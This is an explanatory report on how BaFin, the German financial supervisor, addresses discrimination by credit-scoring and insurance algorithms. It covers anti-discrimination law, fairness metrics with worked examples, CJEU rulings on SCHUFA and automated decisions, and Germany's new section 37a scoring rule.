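# BaFin on algorithmic credit scoring and discrimination

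## How can a credit algorithm discriminate, and when is that unlawful?

The Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) supervises banks, insurers and securities firms in Germany. Since 2018 it has warned that the algorithms these firms use in lending and insurance can discriminate unlawfully. Since 29 July 2026 it has also monitored such systems under the EU AI Act. The main case is credit scoring, in which a lender uses what it knows about an applicant to calculate how likely that person is to repay, expressed as a number.

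Credit scores are meant to distinguish between people, so unequal results alone do not prove unlawful discrimination. German law forbids unequal treatment only for certain characteristics and only in certain contracts, and the ban covers loans unevenly.

### From application to decision

Section 505a of the German Civil Code requires lenders to assess creditworthiness, meaning whether the applicant is likely to repay, before granting a consumer loan. The applicant states income, employment, household costs and existing debts. The bank then usually buys a score from a credit agency such as SCHUFA, which collects payment data and sells scores to lenders and others. The bank's own model estimates the likelihood of repayment from that score, the application form and, for existing customers, their account history. The bank approves applicants above a cut-off and refuses those below it, though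 an employee may review borderline cases. The bank can also use the estimate to set the interest rate.

Two models therefore affect the lending decision. Any distortion in the agency's score enters the bank's model, and the bank may be unable to see how it arose. Since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, how heavily the bank relies on that score has itself been legally significant.

The usual scoring method is logistic regression, which Albers, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2024), in *AI at banks and insurers*, an article by BaFin staff, give as their example of a simple model in common use. It has one formula:

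p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant repays. The x's are inputs, such as income or the number of missed payments, and the b's are weights, which the software sets to fit the bank's past loans as closely as possible. Such a model is easy to interpret because raising an input by one unit multiplies the odds of repayment by e raised to that input's weight. If the weight for missed payments were −0.7, for example, one more missed payment would roughly halve the odds, and an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying would drop to about 82%.

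Machine-learning models, such as large collections of decision trees or neural networks, do not have this fixed form or a readable list of weights. They search the data for thresholds and combinations, so a missed payment may weigh heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another. *Künstliche Intelligenz, Bias und Versicherungen* (Pohlmann, Vossen and colleagues, 2022), a joint study by lawyers and computer scientists at Münster, describes how developers split the data, often 80 to 20, train the model on the larger part and test it on the rest. A model with too few inputs misses relevant factors, while one with too many fits the quirks of the training data and does worse on new cases. Extra complexity does not always improve predictions. The study cites a finding that COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict reoffending, did no better than a plain logistic regression.

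### Where the disadvantage comes from

Either kind of model can produce worse results for women or for a minority even without a field for sex or ethnic origin. The technical term for this is bias, a systematic distortion of a model's results. Bias is not always unlawful, and a model that predicts accurately may still discriminate unlawfully.

One source of discrimination is training data that do not represent the people who apply. Albers and colleagues give the example of a dataset without single women. An algorithm trained on it will still produce a score for a single woman, but without any data on such customers. A group can also be in the data but too small to have much influence on the model, because training usually minimises the total error, and the majority contributes most of it. If a two-year career break predicts repayment problems among men but means very little among women, a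 model trained mostly on men will give women lower scores for it.

A credit model can learn to discriminate when past decisions serve as its training labels, the outcomes it is trained to reproduce. If a bank trains its model on which applications its loan officers approved, the model will copy the officers' habits, including their prejudices. Training on actual repayment is better, but the bank knows the outcome only for people it lent to. If officers rejected applicants from one group who would have repaid, the data contain no repayments from them. Pohlmann and colleagues point out that automation also increases the scale of the problem, because a biased model can affect every decision rather than only those a prejudiced employee makes.

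An algorithm can also discriminate through proxies, which are permitted inputs that correlate with a protected characteristic. Deleting the field for ethnic origin achieves little if postcode, income and education stay in. Researchers cited by the Münster group used Bayesian methods to infer people's ethnicity from their home address and first name, and a scoring model with similar inputs can pick up the same pattern even if nobody intended it. Names alone may be enough. In a 2018 test in England, a car insurance comparison site quoted higher premiums to men with names like Muhammad Khan than to men with traditional English names and identical risk profiles.

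The researchers who inferred ethnicity did so to check algorithms for fairness. Financial firms mostly do not record sensitive characteristics, and data protection law makes it hard for them to start. A bank that has no record of ethnic origin may still be using it indirectly without knowing, and will struggle to find out.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) of 2006 is Germany's main anti-discrimination law for employment and private contracts. Section 3 contains the two definitions relevant here.

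Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A clear example is a model that takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores. The victim need not have the characteristic. *Chancen und Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz und Algorithmen aus antidiskriminierungsrechtlicher Perspektive* (Damar, 2021), a legal opinion for the German data protection foundation, illustrates this with a Bulgarian case. An electricity company had mounted its meters six to seven metres high in mostly Roma districts and no more than two metres high elsewhere. A shopkeeper in one of the Roma districts, who was not Roma herself, could no longer read her meter. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that the ban on direct discrimination could protect her too, because it depends on the ground for the measure,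 not the victim's own origin. By the same reasoning, a lender that lowered scores for a district because of the ethnic group living there would discriminate against all its residents.

Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Damar breaks this into three steps: establishing the disadvantage to the group, finding an individual whom the rule has harmed, and examining the justification. Her example is a bank that refuses to finance homes in certain districts, regardless of the applicant's finances. If ethnic minorities are concentrated there, the rule disadvantages them most and is difficult to justify. If the bank instead lends in those districts but often charges more, the minority is still worse off. However, location can justify a higher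 rate when considered together with the applicant's means and the size of the loan, because it helps determine the value of the property that secures the loan.

Income is similar. A rule based on income disadvantages women, who earn less than men on average. Albers and colleagues regard such a rule as permissible if it has an objective justification. Lenders should seldom find that hard to show, since income affects the ability to repay.

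The use of a proxy can fall under either definition, and according to BaFin it can be hard to tell which. Using a postcode to predict property values falls under indirect discrimination, but choosing it as a stand-in for ethnic origin is direct discrimination. The distinction matters because only the definition of indirect discrimination includes the legitimate-aim test.

Discrimination can be unlawful without intent. Pohlmann and colleagues conclude that an insurer cannot defend itself by saying it did not understand its own system, and their reasoning is not specific to insurers. Under Section 22 AGG, once a customer proves facts that suggest discrimination, the firm must prove that there was none. A firm with an opaque model may be unable to do so, but the customer may never find the facts needed to shift the burden of proof.

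### Which loans the ban covers

Section 19 AGG sorts private contracts into classes, and the list of characteristics depends on the class.

| Type of contract | Characteristics on which section 19 forbids discrimination |
|---|---|
| Mass business and similar contracts | Race or ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability, age, sexual identity |
| Private insurance | The same list |
| Other goods and services available to the public | Race or ethnic origin only |

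Mass business means contracts that firms typically conclude in large numbers, on comparable terms and without regard to who the customer is ("ohne Ansehen der Person"). It also includes contracts where the customer's identity matters only a little. A supermarket sale clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a loan does.

In 2006 the legislature thought that the full list of protected characteristics should not apply to loans, because a lender has to examine each applicant's finances and the person therefore matters a great deal. Damar accepts this for mortgages, where the bank looks closely at the individual and even at future events such as retirement. She rejects it for standardised products such as some instant and small loans, which lenders often pay out within 24 hours. The Federal Court of Justice's criterion for contracts in general is whether there is a strongly individual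 element. Damar argues that the check for these loans has none, so the full list should apply. Several of the standard commentaries support her.

Automated scoring partly supports Damar's view, because a bank that runs every applicant through one model and lends to everyone above the cut-off behaves much like a shop that serves any customer able to pay. But the model only examines the individual's finances, which is exactly what the legislature had in mind, and calculating a separate interest rate for each borrower makes the terms less comparable. Her reading seems the better one for a fixed-price instant loan, but it grows weaker as the assessment becomes more detailed. The Munich Higher Regional Court held in 2014 that supplying credit information is itself mass business, so the agency that sells the score may face a wider ban on discrimination than the bank that uses it.

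An individually assessed loan falls into the last row of the table, which leaves out age, disability, religion and, most controversially, sex. Damar argues that the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services requires Germany to include sex, though she doubts that courts can read it into the present wording. Other commentators think the directive requires no more than the AGG provides. In December 2015, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings over the AGG's limit to mass business.

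More than ten years later, the federal government's bill to amend the AGG, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), addresses the complaint. It would extend the ban on sex discrimination beyond mass business, but only to contracts concluded "ohne Ansehen der Person" (without regard to the person). The legislature relied on that phrase in 2006 to exclude consumer loans, so a woman seeking an individually assessed mortgage might gain nothing. The bill would also give victims four months instead of two to assert their claims. Experts disagreed about the bill at a committee hearing on 5 October (Deutscher Bundestag, *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz*, 2026). At the end of that month, von Stosch judged in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* (2026) that it only partly achieves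 its aims. The revised Consumer Credit Directive addresses the same gap in a different way.

Even where the ban applies, section 20 AGG allows different treatment based on religion, disability, age or sexual identity if there is an objective reason for it. In some settings this also applies to sex, as with separate swimming hours for women. The exception does not cover race or ethnic origin.

### When insurers may differentiate by risk

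For insurance, the law protects all the listed characteristics, whether or not the contract is mass business. The legislature reasoned that insurance often covers elementary risks of life, so a refusal can do serious harm. Damar observes that being refused a loan can be just as serious, but that the legislature did not extend the rule to loans.

In exchange, section 20(2) allows insurers to differentiate by religion, disability, age or sexual identity, but only if the difference follows from a risk-based calculation that draws on statistics. For example, an insurer may charge an older applicant more for life cover because mortality tables support the higher price.

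The exception used to cover sex, because an EU directive let member states permit different premiums and benefits for men and women. The Court of Justice struck that provision down in its Test-Achats ruling of 1 March 2011. Pohlmann and colleagues explain that insurers can no longer justify unequal treatment by sex, however good their statistics. Insurers may still use neutral risk factors, even if these affect one sex more than the other. For example, car insurers charge more for powerful engines, and mostly men drive such cars. Damar considers the surcharge justified because engine power affects speed and speed causes accidents.

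The Münster group gives a hypothetical example of unlawful discrimination. After several thousand contracts, an insurer's pricing algorithm detects that men accept higher premiums than women and begins to quote men more for identical risks. The insurer, not the software developer, is liable to the customer, even though nobody programmed the algorithm to do this. Genetic data are restricted earlier, because the Genetic Diagnostics Act limits whether insurers can request or use test results at all. An algorithm must not derive genetic data from other data either.

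### What fairness metrics can and cannot settle

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a model treats different groups. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants for the same loan. In A, 900 would repay, and in B, 800 would. The last column shows group B after the bank also approves 200 of the group's rejected applicants, chosen at random.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with 200 more approvals |
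|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Approved and repay | 760 | 570 | 685 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 95% | 95% | 85.6% |
| Share of good payers approved | 84.4% | 71.3% | 85.6% |

The original model is even on one metric, since 95% of approved applicants in each group repay. B does worse on the others. Its members are approved less often, and a good payer in B has a smaller chance of approval than a good payer in A. Equalising the approval rates makes the repayment rates unequal. Of the 400 people rejected in B, 230 would have repaid, so approving 200 of them at random adds about 115 good payers and 85 defaults.

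A more careful bank would choose the most promising of those it had rejected and lose less, but the conflict would remain. In each group, the share of all applicants who receive a loan and repay it equals the approval rate multiplied by the repayment rate among those approved. It also equals the share who would repay multiplied by the proportion of them that the bank approves. For A, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.90 × 0.844 = 0.76. For B, 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.80 × 0.7125 = 0.57. If the approval rates and the repayment rates among those approved were both equal, the first product would be the same for both groups. But 90% of A and 80% of B would repay, so the proportion of good payers approved would have to differ. A bank can equalise two of these three metrics, but not all three, as long as the groups' underlying repayment rates differ and the bank makes any good loans.

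Pohlmann and colleagues, however, cite research in which different definitions of fairness led to similar results, and infer that using some suitable metric matters more than which one is used. That may be adequate where groups repay at similar rates, but in the invented example it would hide the whole problem. A real bank would also have to estimate the 900 and the 800, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

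Albers and colleagues doubt that such metrics can ensure non-discrimination by themselves, and the AGG supports that doubt, because the same table can lead to different legal results. If A is men and B is women, the gap of 20 percentage points is good evidence of a particular disadvantage for a standardised instant loan, and the bank has to justify the inputs behind it. For an individually assessed mortgage, the present wording of section 19 gives the women no claim based on sex. If B is an ethnic minority, the ban protects them in both cases. A gap that comes from income is probably defensible, but one that comes from a postcode with no bearing on repayment is not.

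Equal approval rates would not prove that the bank acted lawfully either, because it could approve 80% of both groups and still reject one woman because of her origin. The remedy in the last column is also legally risky. The bank would be choosing people for loans because they belong to B, and a rejected applicant from A with the same file could complain of direct discrimination. The bank would then have to rely on section 5 AGG, which permits suitable and proportionate measures to offset existing disadvantages.

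## What has BaFin told banks and insurers since 2018?

Since 2018 BaFin has published a report, a set of principles and several articles on algorithms in finance, most of which are not binding. The binding duties come from section 25a of the Banking Act (KWG) and section 23 of the Insurance Supervision Act (VAG), which are general requirements for firms to organise their business properly. BaFin interprets both as covering algorithms.

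### The 2018 report

BaFin first covered the subject at length in *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* ("Big data meets artificial intelligence"), a report of about 200 pages published in June 2018. BaFin prepared it with the Boston Consulting Group, a Fraunhofer research institute and a public-sector consultancy. A note at the front calls it a speculative study whose legal assessments do not describe BaFin's administrative practice, so it placed no obligations on banks.

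BaFin warned that an algorithm can use a forbidden characteristic even if nobody has entered it. For example, private health insurers in the EU may not price by sex, but a model that evaluates a customer's biography may infer the customer's sex and price by it. Payment data reveal more, since a change in someone's shopping can point to a pregnancy or a separation. A customer who never disclosed either can hardly link a refusal to it, let alone object. BaFin thought supervisors might have to respond if such methods became so widespread that whole groups of consumers could get certain financial services only at excessive prices or not at all.

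BaFin accepted that deleting the field for sex is not enough, and the report describes ways to intervene in the training data, the learning procedure and the finished output. A developer could, for instance, require the procedure to produce as many positive decisions for women as for men on average. BaFin found no accepted standard for any of this, but it thought the problem and its possible remedies were well enough known for firms to take them into account when planning a project.

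BaFin was firmer about responsibility. Management remains responsible for automated decisions, and BaFin would not accept a model described as an inexplicable black box. It asked for explainability, meaning that a firm can name the main factors behind a particular decision. Full transparency, meaning an understanding of how the whole model behaves, is often out of reach for complex models. But explainability does little to expose discrimination. A rejected applicant may learn that missed payments and a short employment history counted against her, and still not know whether the model rejects women more often than men with similar finances. Finding that out requires comparing results across many applicants. BaFin raised the idea of running algorithms through test scenarios set by the supervisor, but only as something to consider.

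In December 2018, BaFin explained the legal basis in *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. Section 25a KWG requires a business organisation that "ensures compliance with the legal provisions to be observed by the institution". BaFin reads this to mean that an algorithm is part of that organisation, just as an employee is, so others must be able to understand and check the algorithm's decisions. BaFin's main aim was not to introduce new rules. It also said it is a myth that decisions are objectively better merely because an algorithm made them.

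### Why BaFin does not approve algorithms

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) went further in its reply to BaFin's consultation on the report (2018). In a passage on automated investment advice, it proposed an approval process and continuous monitoring for algorithmic decision systems. It argued that supervisors could only sample the work of human advisers, who leave few records, whereas with software they can check the decision process itself. On credit scoring, vzbv complained that the algorithms are black boxes and that the scores usually come from outside companies not subject to financial supervision. For systems with serious effects on people, it wanted a state-backed control system with the power to inspect the logic, order changes or even ban a system. The potential to discriminate would be one criterion for choosing which systems to inspect.

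BaFin received 31 responses and summarised them anonymously, without yet evaluating them, in *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2019). Some respondents wanted providers to prove that their systems do not discriminate. Others opposed an approval process, which they expected to stifle innovation and put financial firms at a disadvantage against unregulated technology companies. Respondents also argued that illegal discrimination is easier to prevent in insurance than in other industries, because insurers may differentiate only by characteristics relevant to the risk, and never by sex. That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrary pricing, but it does not deal with proxies, since an input that stands in for sex may well predict claims.

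Several respondents also raised the practical difficulty that a firm needs data on a characteristic to rule out its influence on a model. Felix Hufeld, then BaFin's president, said in an interview published with the summary that supervisors would not "shoot from the hip" in setting standards and should first let good practice develop in the industry.

BaFin (2020) then rejected a general approval process for algorithms. It had no legal basis for one, and it considered a large-scale review unfeasible and, for most algorithms, hardly worthwhile. An algorithm that works in one setting may fail in another, and its results depend on the data, so BaFin looks at the whole decision process and intervenes where it sees a risk. It makes exceptions where the law requires approval, such as for the internal models that banks and insurers use to calculate their regulatory capital, but those approvals are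 meant to protect the firm's solvency rather than to protect loan applicants from unfair treatment.

The point about context is a good argument against a one-off seal of approval, but a weaker one against the continuous monitoring that vzbv also wanted, which would look at the algorithm in use. BaFin also noted that firms have no general duty to notify it of the algorithms they use for decisions. It may therefore learn about a discriminatory lending model only if it asks or somebody complains.

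### The 2021 principles

BaFin's closest equivalent to a rulebook for algorithms is *Big data and artificial intelligence* (2021), a 16-page set of principles for using them in decision-making. BaFin calls the principles "preliminary ideas for minimum supervisory requirements", which firms can already use as guidance. It described them in its announcement (2021) as "but a milestone". Existing rules that are stricter take precedence.

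Under the principles, senior management is responsible for all significant business decisions, including those based on algorithms, and needs enough technical expertise for the task. If a service provider supplies the application, management must also supervise the outsourcing. A bank that buys scores or software therefore cannot simply refer a regulator to the supplier.

Two of the principles deal with discrimination. Under one, firms should prevent bias from development through to use. Bias can come from poor data, from inputs that the model weights too heavily, or from staff who systematically misread correct results. The other covers characteristics that the law forbids firms to use when they calculate risks and prices. BaFin warns against using these characteristics or approximations of them, and tells firms to set up checks, including statistical ones, to rule out discrimination. The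 consequences it mentions are mainly damage to reputation, legal risks in some cases, and possible measures by BaFin itself.

BaFin's advice on documentation is more concrete. A firm should record why it chose a model and how it trained and validated it. If it chooses a complex model, it should explain why the gain in accuracy justifies the complexity. The data must contain information on all relevant subgroups, and for highly risk-sensitive decisions the firm should keep the data itself. Before the model goes live, someone who did not build it should validate it, or at least review the validation. The firm should then repeat the validation at fixed intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the incoming data, the economy or the law. A court ruling that limits how lenders may use scores would be a reason to validate again.

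BaFin also wants employees to do more than accept whatever the algorithm proposes. It suggests a series of thresholds. When a result crosses the first, a person has to approve it. At the second, someone also checks the input data for anything unusual, and at the third the process stops until the firm has examined the model. This is a sensible way to catch unusual results, but it is poorly suited to detecting discrimination. If a model gives every woman a slightly lower score, no single result looks unusual, and the scores may not cross any of the thresholds.

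The law firm Taylor Wessing complained in *Regulation of the use of big data and AI by insurance undertakings* that BaFin "remains vague" about avoiding bias, and that it can be hard in practice to find where bias arises. BaFin's principles contain four worked examples, on motor insurance priced by driving behaviour, credit ratings for companies, sanctions screening and fund management. None shows how to test for bias or for a forbidden characteristic, and none involves a consumer loan.

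The principles are also weak in scope, because they apply primarily to algorithms that are complex, frequently recalibrated and highly automated. A logistic regression that a bank refits once a year may be highly automated, but it is neither complex nor frequently recalibrated, and it can still discriminate.

### What BaFin found in lending

In 2022, BaFin examined what banks were doing by analysing data on Germany's smaller banks (those the European Central Bank does not supervise directly) and questioning banking associations, IT providers and credit agencies. It reported the results on 12 July 2023 in *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023).

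Some banks had fully automated instalment loans, mostly involving employees only for new customers. BaFin found no full automation in home finance, where staff still verify the data and the property's value. This supports one of Damar's premises, that a person is least likely to look at applications for the standardised loans to which the AGG's full list of characteristics most plausibly applies. Banks did not tell customers when they used machine learning.

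BaFin found "only a few cases" of rating procedures that involved discrimination, for example by sex, and reported that the procedures had since been revised. These cases are evidence that the problem was real, but it is harder to judge how common it was, because BaFin did not publish the number of procedures it examined or its test for discrimination. BaFin also did not say what happened to the applicants whom the faulty procedures had scored.

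According to BaFin, banks had also stopped using residence and origin as inputs, and so had the SCHUFA scores they obtained. BaFin conceded that financial inputs such as income still correlate with characteristics such as sex or origin, but said that supervisory law requires lenders to consider a borrower's finances. That requirement is a good reason to keep income in the model. It is less reassuring about the inputs banks have dropped, because BaFin had accepted in 2018 that deleting a field is not enough.

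The article also announced closer supervision. BaFin was about to add a module on models, AT 4.3.5, to its Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk), the circular that spells out section 25a KWG for banks. MaRisk is not a statute, but BaFin uses it to supervise banks, so the module has more force than the 2021 principles. It covers data quality, predictive quality, explainability and transparency. BaFin said supervisors should in future examine more closely whether rating procedures use unlawfully discriminatory parameters. Such an examination would detect a field for sex but could miss a proxy unless the supervisor also compares results.

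### The 2024 article on fairness

Albers and colleagues, four members of BaFin's banking and insurance supervision staff, published the fullest account of BaFin's position in August 2024. It is a journal article, so it creates no new duties. The article distinguishes three meanings of "fairness" that discussions of AI often confuse.

Fairness can mean three things. Algorithmic fairness means that a model treats people and groups uniformly, which developers usually check with statistics. Legal fairness means avoiding unequal treatment that the law prohibits, and it varies from country to country. Fairness can also mean freedom from bias. A model can be fair in one sense but not in another. For example, if a bank trains a model on data from an economic boom, the model may overestimate everybody's chance of repaying, which is bias but need not disadvantage any protected group.

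The article sorts fairness metrics into three families. The simplest compares predictions between groups, such as approval rates. The second compares predictions with what happened, such as repayment rates among those approved. The third compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. For example, if the model gives each of 100 women and 100 men a 90% chance of repaying, about 90 people in each group should repay. These metrics conflict with one another. They also all describe groups, so Albers and colleagues consider them unsuitable for detecting discrimination against an individual.

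They are also cautious about explanation tools, which are additional algorithms meant to show why a complex model reached its result. One well-known tool, LIME, fits a simple model to cases similar to the one in question, as BaFin explained in the interview *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Such tools are themselves models with their own assumptions. Albers and colleagues write that one can easily construct cases in which a model's decision is based on a protected characteristic but typical tools do not flag it.

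For example, a model might take 10 points off the score of every woman under 40 and add 10 points for every older woman. If the bank has equal numbers of applicants from both groups, a tool that reports only the average effect of each input will put the effect of sex at zero, although sex changes every woman's score. Comparing the average scores of women and men could also miss the effect. The model harms younger women because of their sex and age combined, which Albers and colleagues call intersectional discrimination. They give the example of a female job applicant whom an employer rejects because, at her age, she might soon become pregnant.

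Because of these limits, they say, firms must have review processes that look for sources of discrimination, reduce what they find and allow for the weaknesses of the available methods. Firms should also assign responsibility clearly and train the staff who develop and use the models. Human supervision may be essential in some cases. Generative AI makes the task harder because firms usually buy it and do not know in detail what data the supplier trained it on.

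As the legal basis, the article cites section 25a(1) KWG for banks and section 23(1) VAG for insurers. Neither mentions algorithms or discrimination, but both require proper organisation, which includes complying with laws such as the AGG. A bank whose model breaks the AGG may therefore also have an organisational failing that BaFin can pursue. The argument is sound, but it has the same gaps as the AGG. If section 19 AGG does not forbid sex discrimination in an individually assessed mortgage, a bank that practises it has not broken that provision. BaFin could still object to a model that underestimates women's ability to repay, because section 25a also covers business requirements. That objection would not apply to a model that disadvantages women but predicts accurately.

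The article's wording leaves the point open. Firms must prevent "unjustified" discrimination, which current law already allows BaFin to address, but the promise of "decisive action" applies to "illegal" discrimination. Discrimination in an individually assessed loan may be unjustified but not illegal.

### Are simple models fairer?

BaFin prefers simple models such as logistic regression to black boxes when results are comparable, because simple models are easier to understand and make bias easier to identify. A reviewer can read the weight of each input, ask why the input is there and have it removed. But the reviewer can still fail to recognize that an input is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

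In an invented example, 77% of borrowers from an ethnic minority repay their loans, compared with 90% of other borrowers, and neither rate varies by district. The minority makes up 80% of borrowers in one district and 10% in the rest of the city. The bank does not record ethnic origin and fits a logistic regression to predict repayment, with district as the only input.

| | The district | Rest of the city |
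|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 90% = 79.6% | 0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 90% = 88.7% |
| Odds of repayment | 3.90 | 7.85 |

The model gives the district a weight of ln(3.90 / 7.85), or about −0.7, which halves the estimated odds of repayment for every resident. With a cut-off at 85%, the bank rejects the whole district, including residents from outside the minority, 90% of whom would repay. In this example, living in the district has no effect of its own on repayment and is only a proxy for ethnic origin. The reviewer can see the −0.7 but cannot tell from it whether the cause is the local economy or the ethnic origin of the residents. To find out, the reviewer would need data on origin, which the bank does not have.

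Removing the district would solve this case, but in a model with 20 inputs, the same effect could be spread over occupation, length of employment and type of housing, each with a small weight that looks harmless.

Simplicity can make a model less fair. A basic logistic regression must apply the same weight to everyone, so in the earlier example of the career break, men and women would get the same compromise penalty. A more flexible model might learn the difference, but it would need data on sex or a proxy for it, which raises legal problems. BaFin's condition that results be comparable therefore needs a closer definition, because two models may be equally accurate overall while one does much worse for a small group. A bank that follows BaFin's advice should compare the models group by group before it chooses the simpler one.

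### What BaFin has left open

In 2018 BaFin asked which controls might help firms avoid discrimination. By 2021 it wanted statistical checks, and in 2024 its staff wrote that existing law was enough to let it intervene. The underlying duty hardly changed in those years, since BaFin was already applying section 25a to algorithms in 2018. The larger legal change came with its AI Act mandate in July 2026.

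None of the documents from 2018 to 2024 specifies a fairness metric that firms must use, or how large a gap between groups must be before firms have to explain it. BaFin could set a figure that triggers a review without deciding its outcome. There is a case against going further and setting a fixed limit, because the legality of a gap depends on its cause, and a bank might treat any gap below the limit as permitted. But without any figure, a bank can choose the test that suits it. The bank in the earlier example of groups A and B could report the equal repayment rates and leave out the gap in approvals.

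BaFin has also not explained how firms should run the statistical checks it asks for when they hold no data on the characteristic in question. A bank can usually compare results by age, and often by sex, but seldom by ethnic origin.

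## What do the SCHUFA ruling and the new consumer credit rules add?

BaFin directs its expectations at firms, so a rejected applicant cannot rely on them. Her rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, since 20 November 2026, from Germany's new consumer credit rules.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22(1) GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a ban, which a firm can break even if nobody objects. A firm may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must then at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Firms may use "special categories" of data in such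 decisions only in narrow cases. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), case C-634/21, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

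On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered yes. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also clearly affected applicants, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when it is too low. The CJEU added that the opposite answer would leave a gap. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

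An agency whose scores lenders rely on this heavily therefore needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one German provision that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). It doubted that this was enough, because section 31 regulated how firms use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court but specified that an authorising law must include safeguards against discriminatory effects.

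### How much human review is enough?

The CJEU did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants score below its cut-off. The bank refuses 190 of them, and another 200 applicants for other reasons, such as low income. Low scores then account for fewer than half of its 390 refusals, so the bank could call the score one factor among several. But an applicant with a low score has a 95% chance of refusal, which is the figure that matches the Wiesbaden court's finding. If the bank refused only 110 of the 200 applicants with low scores, the outcome would be much harder to predict from the score.

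Article 22 GDPR probably still applies if an employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the score. Her involvement matters if she has the information and authority to depart from the score, and sometimes does. The judgment sets no minimum rate of departures. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* (Cloisters) notes that lawyers had worried about the word "solely" long before the case. The CJEU did not have to settle what it means for lenders, because SCHUFA's calculation involved no human judgment. The ruling is easier to apply to the fully automated instalment loans that BaFin found in 2022 than to mortgages.

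### What the applicant must be able to understand

*CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025), case C-203/22, concerned what people must be told about an automated credit check. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after a check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the court enforcing that decision did not know what the agency had to disclose.

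On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the applicant can understand which of her data it used and how. The firm does not have to disclose the algorithm, and doing so would help few applicants. For a logistic regression, telling her that two missed payments lowered her score most would be more useful than giving her the formula.

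Trade secrets can limit what the applicant sees, but the firm has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Data Protection Hub) describes this as an in camera procedure, held without the applicant present. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* (datenschutz notizen) treats that rule as unlawful after the judgment.

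### Section 37a: Germany's new scoring rule

Germany replaced section 31 BDSG with a new section 37a. The previous government had proposed a version of section 37a to the Bundestag in response to the SCHUFA ruling, but the version now in force is part of the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which implements the revised Consumer Credit Directive. The Bundestag passed the law on 17 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November.

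Article 22 allows national law to authorise automated scores, and Section 37a does so only if the firm leaves certain data out. The same law sets narrower limits for the lender's creditworthiness assessment.

| Data | Automated score under section 37a | Assessment for an ordinary consumer loan |
|---|---|---|
| Special categories, such as ethnic origin or health | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Data from social networks | Forbidden | Forbidden |
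| Sex, age, name | Forbidden | No specific ban |
| Address | Forbidden | No specific ban |
| Payments into and out of bank accounts | Forbidden | No specific ban, and the lender must consider income and spending |

The old section 31 allowed a score to use address data as long as it also used other data. The bank in the earlier example, whose model used only the applicant's district, could have complied by adding one more input. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee explained in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) that this rule was based on an underestimate of the risk of discrimination and was easy to circumvent.

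The new list removes the best-known proxy but leaves others, such as occupation and length of employment. It could also make it harder to build a fairer model, because section 37a forbids using sex to weigh a career break differently for men and women. The ban covers only the data used to create a score, so it does not prevent testing a finished score for differences between women and men, though general data protection law still applies to such a test.

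The ban on account data creates a practical problem for banks, which use existing customers' account history in their own models. The committee wrote that the ban does not affect special statutory duties to consider income. A bank can therefore ask for proof of salary, but it is less clear how much of an account history its model may process.

The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger fraud prevention and harm consumers. The committee replied in part that separate fraud checks, such as matching addresses in online retail, fall outside section 37a. The credit agency CRIF had argued in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (Lobbyregister, 2024) that the earlier draft was partly contrary to EU law. The SCHUFA ruling gives that objection some support, because the CJEU said that member states may not add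 their own conditions to several of the GDPR's grounds for processing data.

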